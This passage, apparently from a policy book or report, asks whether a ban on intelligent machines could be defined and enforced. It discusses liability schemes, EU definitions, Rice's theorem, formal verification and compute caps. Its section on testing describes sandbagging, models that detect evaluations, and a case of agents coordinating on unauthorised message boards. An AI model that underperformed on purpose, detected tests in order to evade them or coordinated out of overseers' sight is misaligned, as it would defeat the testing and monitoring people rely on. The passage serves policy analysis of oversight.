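Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that a ban needs a precise definition, while a rule for managing risky systems can have grey areas. His main ban would cover systems that use more than a set amount of computation, which he treats as a rough proxy for ability. He would also forbid inherently dangerous work, such as building programs that replicate or improve themselves. He admits that a hard line is more difficult to draw for AGI because people won't agree on whether it exists, so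 his first remedy there is liability.

In the United States, someone harmed by a program ordinarily has to show that its maker was at fault. Under *strict* liability, the maker has to pay regardless of fault, as with explosives or wild animals. Under *joint and several* liability, all the companies responsible for a product are liable and have to settle their shares among themselves. Aguirre would apply both rules to any system that is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could order dangerous training to stop.

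A developer could return to ordinary liability through a *safe harbour* by showing that the system is *weak* (below human experts at its intended tasks), *narrow* (limited to a fixed set of tasks) or *passive* (largely unable to act without a person, even after modest modification). Low computing power or a guarantee of safety would also be enough. A government agency, or an auditor it approves, would check the evidence. Separate safety regulation would depend on how strong the system is in capability, generality and autonomy. If it is strong in two of these, the developer would have to register it and submit to independent audits. If it is strong in all three, the developer would need permission before training it.

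Aguirre gives examples of what he means by strong. Financial trading programs are strongly autonomous. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, is strongly general but neither autonomous nor at expert level. OpenAI's later model o3 is at expert level. AlphaFold is expert at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins.

By these tests, the thermostat is strong in none of the three properties, the route planner is strong only in intelligence, and the pricing program is strong only in autonomy. A language model as good as o3 is strong in both generality and intelligence, so its maker would have to claim that it is passive to avoid strict liability. That claim is doubtful, because the frozen-food company needed only a short script to put the model in charge of a cold store. The network is strong in all three properties, so strict liability would apply to it.

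More than a hundred contributors to a scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 also treated the three properties separately and matched each with a way to limit it. Engineers can limit autonomy by *sandboxing* a system, which restricts what it can affect. They can limit generality by making a model *unlearn* a dangerous subject. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for easy jobs, such as answering many of the questions people ask chatbots. None of these methods requires drawing a line around intelligence as a whole. But unlearning is still unreliable. Testers have restored the removed knowledge with a few hundred steps of further training, even in models designed to resist this, and unlearning also erases some useful knowledge.

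### Five machines, five verdicts

| Machine | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Bundy | EU AI Act | Aguirre's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Close to the bottom | None | Low on every dimension | Not AI | Ordinary |
| Route planner | Very low | None | High on one | Unclear | Ordinary |
| Learning pricing program | Low, but above the planner | Very little | Moderate on one | AI | Ordinary |
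| Language model that only answers | Probably the highest of the four | Depends on what counts as learning | High on several | AI | Ordinary only if it is truly passive |
| Network of all four | At least the model's, if the parts work well together | At least the pricing program's | High on several | AI, probably as one system | Strict |

The definitions classify the thermostat the same way but differ on the planner, which Karnofsky considered far more intelligent than himself at its job. The planner has no intelligence by Chollet's definition and expert intelligence by Aguirre's, and it may or may not count as AI under European law. A legislator who asked experts where intelligence begins would get conflicting answers and have to choose between them.

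### How small steps add up

Legg and Hutter describe a series of learners that shows why any threshold is a choice. The simplest, the table-keeping learner they rank above Deep Blue, never learns to win a game that rewards it for changing its action every time, because it can't connect its next action with its last one. If an engineer extends the table to cover the last two rounds, it wins.

Both versions do badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward now and climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which is worth much more. A third version climbs because it adds up the next two expected rewards instead of counting only the next one. The engineer can keep adding memory or steps of foresight, and each version will generally score higher than the last. No single addition turns a tool into a mind, so although the legislator can still pick one and forbid everything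 beyond it, the choice has to be justified on other grounds, such as the harm that machines beyond it do.

### Abilities that stop counting as intelligence

People also tend to stop calling a task intelligent once machines do it routinely. Bruiger says the notion of intelligence used in AI depends on culture and even on generation. Bundy, for example, lists the chess program Deep Blue among the most successful AI systems of recent decades, but a chess program of its general type is no longer AI under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that software does only basic data processing.

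That is reasonable in a law about new risks, because people have had time to learn how old software fails. In a ban, it would let the limit drift. Suppose a country forbids learning pricing programs and its neighbours don't. After twenty years the neighbours regard them as ordinary software, and a ban that follows ordinary usage would begin to allow them, though they are as capable as before. The Erewhonians' cutoff date, by contrast, was fixed. Drafters could prevent the drift by naming forbidden methods, such as training on data, and leaving the word "intelligent" out of the rule.

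### Program, product or network

They would also have to say what the rule applies to. A language model stored on a disk is a long list of numbers that does nothing, but the product built on it may include a search engine, a memory and permission to spend money. Aguirre's examples raise the same problem. He counts MuZero, a DeepMind program, as strongly general because it can learn many different games. That is true of the learning method, but each trained copy plays only the game it trained on, so someone judging a copy would call it narrow.

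Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system and together materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, and it applies the same principle to linked agents. Human involvement, such as having somebody approve each answer, doesn't remove the high-risk label either.

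This approach suits the frozen-food company, which built its network deliberately, much better than it suits a bank, a shipping firm and a hospital whose programs merely exchange data. The high-risk categories depend mainly on the provider's intended purpose, and nobody intended a purpose for those programs in combination. Joint and several liability has a similar gap, because the three firms never made a product together.

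Judging the largest possible unit would close the gap, but the results would be absurd. If everything that exchanges data counts as one machine, a single language model makes the whole internet intelligent. A thermostat in Leeds would then be part of an illegal network because someone in Lima had connected a chatbot. To avoid this, regulators would need a rule about how closely machines must depend on each other to count as one, and that dependence also comes in degrees.

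### Speed limits and lists of drugs

Supporters of the limit can reply that laws often draw lines like these. Speed limits save lives even though driving at 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 30. Legislators ban drugs by listing them, without first agreeing on what makes a drug dangerous.

The comparison to a speed limit is a good answer to the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. But speed limits work because police can measure speed and because crashes get worse as speed rises. Nobody can compute universal intelligence, and a system that was superb only at designing pathogens would score low despite being dangerous.

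A list of forbidden methods looks more promising, but it could still allow programs that learn. It might forbid any program that relies on numbers a computer has adjusted to fit data. Last week's average temperature is such a number, so the rule would need a threshold, say 1,000 adjusted numbers. The pricing programs in the best-known simulations would be illegal, because their tables had 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 numbers. If the owner cut the list of possible prices from 15 to 9, the table would have 81 rows and 9 columns, or 729 numbers, and the program would be legal even though it would still learn.

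Drug laws have the same trouble when chemists alter a molecule slightly. Legislators respond by adding the new drug to the list or by banning close relatives of the drugs already on it. Software is easier to alter than a molecule, so a list of banned software would need constant revision, but it can still prevent a good deal of harm even if it is always somewhat out of date. Another remedy is to let regulators use discretion, as the Commission does when it tells them to judge each system on its own characteristics instead of applying the definition mechanically. Companies would find this much harder to accept if a wrong decision made a product illegal than if it only meant extra paperwork.

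### What each line would ban

| Line | Useful software it would forbid | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence, with some agreed test | General language models | Superhuman programs with a single task |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | Programs that keep learning from their users | Any system whose makers freeze it before sale |
| A limit on each separate ability | Only programs that excel at a listed ability | Everything that nobody thought to list |
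| The EU definition of AI | Spam filters, fraud detection, programs that read medical scans, searches for new drugs | Chess programs like Deep Blue, fixed pricing rules |
| Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Highly capable general agents | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, expert chatbots that can't act |

(Aguirre would mostly make the systems in the last row expensive and subject to approval, and the EU doesn't ban software for being AI, so the table turns both into something stricter than their authors propose.)

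The last two lines are the most usable. Aguirre's would rule out the fewest useful programs, but it permits a great deal of intelligence, so it isn't the strict proposal. It also leaves difficult cases to judgement. He suggests that an expert system for virology should probably face closer scrutiny than its narrowness and passivity would imply. The regulator would then be assessing what the system can do to people rather than how intelligent it is.

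The European definition is closer to the strict proposal, because it separates software that infers from software that follows rules people wrote. Lawyers already work with it, and a legislature could turn it into a ban by adding a list of exceptions. So premise 3 holds in the limited sense that people can draw a line and apply it to most machines. But the line would be based on how software is made, which often has little to do with how dangerous a machine is.

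Suppose two petrol stations use identical price tables. One owner typed hers in by hand, and the other's came from a program that learned it and then stopped learning. Under the European approach, only the second table is AI, because it came from training. Drivers pay the same at both stations, and neither table shows where its numbers came from.

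## Whether compliance could be checked

An inspector who saw only those two price tables couldn't tell which owner had broken a ban on trained programs. Premise 4 is that people can check whether machines stay below the limit. Inspectors could read a machine's program, test what the machine does, or measure how much calculation went into it. These methods work well on a simple machine, such as a thermostat, with an honest owner, but they are less reliable when the machine is complicated or the owner has something to hide.

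### Reading the program

The ideal inspector would be a program that could read the text of any other program and always finish with the correct answer, "intelligent" or "not intelligent". A result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 appears to rule out such a program.

*Rice's theorem* concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Mathematicians call such a property *undecidable*.

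The proof builds on the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable. Suppose somebody had a procedure that could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. She could then write a program D that reads the text of a program P and uses the procedure to check whether P would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Now she gives D its own text. If the procedure predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if it predicts that D will run forever, D stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

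Now suppose somebody has a checker for intelligence. Let G be an intelligent program, and let M be any program with an input w. An engineer writes a new program, T, with two steps:

1. Run M on w and throw away the result.
2. Read the user's question and answer it exactly as G would.

If M stops on w, T reaches the second step and behaves like G, so T is intelligent. If M never stops on w, T never answers anything, so T isn't intelligent. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether M stops on w. No procedure can do that for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

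*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same construction, with a harmful act as the second step, to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. The paper adds that the same limit applies to deciding whether a machine is intelligent, so people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks they have misapplied the theorem. He asks readers to imagine a ChatGPT that gives the same answers but takes a year over each. Most people would consider it less intelligent. If speed matters, two programs with identical answers can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of that kind. Fox claims only that nobody has proved a checker impossible, not that one exists.

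He is right about the theorem, but with a small change the proof also works for many definitions that count speed. Let T run M for only as many steps as there are characters in the user's question. If M hasn't stopped by then, T answers as G would, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. T is now almost as fast as G. If M never stops, T always answers well. If M stops after a thousand steps, T answers every question of a thousand characters or more with nonsense. A checker that could tell these cases apart would again solve the halting problem.

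The argument fails if the definition covers only questions up to some maximum length, because an inspector could in principle try them all. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes such a check for a neural network with a fixed input size. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L inputs to try. A question of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, and 2^800 has 241 digits. Real computers have finite memory, so the obstacle is usually the time a check would take rather than logical impossibility.

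### What an inspector could still prove

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write code so that its properties are easier to prove. CSER accepts that complex programs will still surprise people in practice.

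A regulator could use this by requiring owners to supply a proof that each program meets the rule. A simple program would check the proof. Any program without one would be illegal, even if it were harmless.

A rule that allows only programs proved to be below the intelligence limit has to reject some that are in fact below it. Suppose a program T is built to exceed the limit exactly when another program, M, stops. If every unintelligent T had a proof that it was unintelligent, a computer could run M and search for that proof at the same time, and one or the other would eventually show whether M stops. No method can determine this for every program. The rule would therefore bar some owners from using harmless software, which a cautious government might accept.

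Melo and colleagues recommend building systems only from parts with proofs, joined in ways that keep the proofs valid. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a stack of layers always finishes. That guarantee can disappear if someone puts the network in a loop, with each output leading to another input, because the loop may never end even though each round does. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of rounds would restore the guarantee. Networks of machines complicate this, because two machines that reply to each other's messages form a loop that neither owner wrote.

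The strict proposal has an advantage here, because inspectors can often check how a program is built even when they can't predict what it does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of a rule limiting a machine's description to 100 states, which an inspector can check by counting. A law could require every loop to have a fixed maximum number of rounds and forbid the program from storing anything between uses.

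A thermostat would pass these rules, but so would a language model that gives answers of limited length, so the rules don't separate intelligent programs from the rest. A limit on size would exclude the language model, which contains billions of numbers. But the owner could then install a short, simple program that carries out any instructions it fetches from another computer.

Machines that don't change are also easier to keep certified. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can determine, for every safe program that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he calls "narrow", can have a lasting certificate. The proof supports a ban on learning, but the term "narrow" is misleading because a frozen language model has stopped changing and can still answer questions on a wide range of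 subjects.

### How large a program people have verified

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. One of the best-known successes is seL4, a *kernel*, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code at the first complete proof in 2009, and that the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. The work took about 20 person-years, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026).

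In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) says he largely gave up this kind of work around 2015, after twelve years, because the proofs were too large and too hard to maintain. When the seL4 team added one feature, proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. Donaldson also cites a study of large verification projects suggesting that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long. The seL4 team has still maintained its proofs. seL4's *Fact Sheet* lists 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a proved property since 2009.

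AI has recently made verification much faster. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, using AI agents to help write the proofs. The researchers designed the overall approach and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. A separate program checked every step of the proofs, so nobody had to trust the agents.

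| Kernel | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days |

(The xv6 proof covers the hardware in much more detail, so the two projects aren't strictly comparable.)

Both kernels have fewer than 10,000 lines, while Donaldson writes about testing industrial software with millions of lines. He hopes AI will close that gap. The limit would forbid such AI, so verifying a small kernel would again take about 20 person-years.

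A proof also covers only the statement that somebody wrote down. One result for xv6 is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that this doesn't guarantee the system will print anything. They also didn't prove that one program can't leak data to another. Before the AWS failure of 2025, an engineer could have proved that one Enactor, running alone, always installed its list correctly. The proof would have been correct, but it wouldn't have covered the danger from a second Enactor.

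### Testing what a machine can do

Most software has no proof, so inspectors would have to test it. A test gives only a lower bound on ability. If a machine designs a working pathogen in a test, it can design pathogens, but if it fails, the inspector learns only that it failed on those questions, with those tools, in the time allowed. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who similarly said that testing can be used to show the presence of faults in programs, but "never to show their absence".

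Suppose an inspector gives a machine 300 independent tasks of some dangerous kind and it fails them all. If its chance of succeeding at each task is p, its chance of failing all 300 is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the machine succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, but not that it never succeeds. If a million copies each tried once with a 1 per cent chance of success, about 10,000 would succeed.

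More running time has a similar effect. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A machine that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. This helps the owner only if a person or program can recognise the successful attempt. Recognising success is easy when the task is to open a lock, but hard when it is to write a good economic plan.

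Tools can raise ability further, and so can a better way of organising the work. A language model that makes mistakes in long multiplication stops making them once it can use a calculator. An inspector who tested one model by itself on the Towers of Hanoi would have badly underestimated what its owner could do by splitting the puzzle into single moves and voting on each. A test result can also go out of date without any change to the machine, because somebody finds a better way to use it.

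Even machines without intelligence can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution properly only while a test was running. A programmer could similarly hide an ability behind a 64-bit password. An inspector trying a billion passwords a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

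A trained model may be deceptive without anyone having intended it. Researchers call a system's deliberate underperformance in a test *sandbagging*. In a 2025 exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide abilities, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. By 2026, researchers regarded models that can tell when they are being tested as a practical problem for safety testing, not just a theoretical one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July, for instance, had read about the test they were taking.

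The simplest machines don't have this problem. A thermostat that reads temperatures from −30 to 30 degrees in tenths of a degree has 601 possible readings, and if it has no clock, memory or other input, an inspector can try every one. The strict proposal would be easy to enforce if every machine were this simple and inspectors could first confirm that it contained nothing else.

### Counting the calculations

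*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, a floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. It is easy to hide what an AI system can do, but much harder to hide a building full of specialised chips and the power lines that feed it. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits on compute through the supply chain.

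He would require developers to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP and systems that run faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. He would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and running above 10^20 FLOP per second. He would cap speed because a system that thinks very fast could get too far ahead of the people overseeing it. Nvidia's H100 chip, widely used in the early 2020s, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so about a thousand of them would reach the reporting threshold and about 100,000 would reach the cap. At the capped speed, a developer would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

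Aguirre wants makers to build security features into the chips, as they already do for phones. One feature would confirm where a chip is. The maker puts a secret key in the chip, and a computer at a known place sends it a random number, which the chip has to sign with the key and return. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t/2

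where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several computers narrow down the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

*Metering* would limit how much a chip calculates. The chip would count its operations and stop when it used up its allowance, and a regulator would have to send a signed code before it could continue. An H100 with an allowance of 10^21 FLOP would run for about eleven and a half days at full speed. To reach 10^27 FLOP, a developer would need a million of these allowances, which would be hard for the regulator to overlook.

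A chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may exchange data with at high speed. If each H100 could connect at high speed only to others in an approved group of a thousand, no group could run faster than about 10^18 FLOP per second. The groups could still exchange data over slower, ordinary connections, so large training runs would remain possible but be less efficient.

These features would show where chips are and how heavily they are used, but not what they are computing. A weather forecast and a language model can use the same amount of compute. Chips already sold would also lack the features, and a government that wanted to cheat might extract the keys.

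A fixed cap also gets weaker as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, has estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level falls roughly threefold each year. If that continues, a cap of C permits after t years what would once have taken C × 3^t:

| Years after the cap | What 10^27 FLOP achieves, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Cap needed to keep ability at the original level |
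|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^24 |

After three years, the same cap permits what once needed 27 times as much compute. A regulator who lowered the cap to keep up would have to set it below Aguirre's original reporting threshold after a little over four years. After about nine and a half years, a single H100 running for a year could do what the original cap was meant to prevent. Nobody knows whether efficiency will keep improving this fast for that long.

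Linked systems also weaken the cap. If a hundred companies each run a system at just under 10^18 FLOP per second, none of them has to report it. If they connect their systems, the combined rate is almost 10^20, where Aguirre's ban begins. The systems would lose some of this power waiting for each other's messages, but the loss might be small for work that divides easily. A reporting rule would have to count connected machines together, and the regulator would have to know about the connections.

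The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised) has proposed a much stricter treaty. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it above 10^22. Both figures are a thousandth of Aguirre's. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the hundred companies couldn't go unnoticed. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because these make a fixed cap less effective. This restriction would be harder to enforce than the limits on hardware, since inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips more easily than they can learn what researchers are thinking about.

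Even the stricter treaty falls far short of banning intelligence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the treaty would still allow a training run of that size under monitoring. The pricing programs that learned to keep prices high in a simulated market used far less compute. If each program needed about 100 operations in each of 850,000 periods, it used fewer than 10^8 FLOP in all. Aguirre's reporting threshold for training is about 10^17 times as high. Inspectors would have to monitor every laptop to catch programs like these by measuring compute.

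### A network with many owners

When a bank, a shipping firm and a hospital connect their programs, each can show an inspector its own machine but not the whole network, and none has the right to look inside the others' computers. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands" and accept that central oversight of a large network may not be possible.

Inspectors also cannot test every combination in advance. Forty machines can form about a trillion groups, and testing them all at one per second would take nearly 35,000 years. Proofs have the same problem. Ten machines with a thousand possible states each have up to 10^30 states between them, because any state of one may occur with any state of the others. Donaldson describes ways of ignoring combinations that don't matter, but they work best when the machines are alike or hardly affect each other, which may not be true of a network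 built by unrelated firms.

The alternative is to watch the network while it runs for the signs of patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, such as stable clusters with heavy traffic and groups that solve problems their members can't solve alone. They add that general ability may build up gradually, so it may be necessary to track how fast the group's abilities are growing as well as whether they have crossed a threshold.

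Regulators could probably watch for clusters, since internet and cloud companies can see which machines exchange a lot of data even when encryption hides the content. But heavy traffic is weak evidence, because video services also produce it. To find out whether a group can solve problems its members can't, somebody has to know what the group is doing and test the members separately, which requires every owner's cooperation.

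The OpenAI incident suggests that people could easily miss the signs. One company owned all the machines and had records of what the agents wrote, so it was far better placed to spot them than any regulator of a mixed network would be. Its agents still organised on unauthorised message boards. The investigators needed AI programs to get through the records, and a country that had banned intelligent machines would not have such programs.

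A network of simple machines would be even harder to spot, because it might do great damage without showing any unusual ability. The trading programs in the flash crash didn't jointly solve a problem that they had failed to solve individually, and the programs that deleted AWS's addresses exchanged very little data. A map of which machines depend on which would be more useful for these dangers. A regulator could require the operators of power, water, payments and hospitals to list every outside system whose failure would stop their own. Such a list needs no definition of intelligence, and an inspector can check parts of it by disconnecting a system during a planned test and seeing what else stops. The list would never be complete, since even AWS, which owned both ends of the link that locked some Redshift users out in every region, seems to have discovered what depended on that link only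 when it failed.
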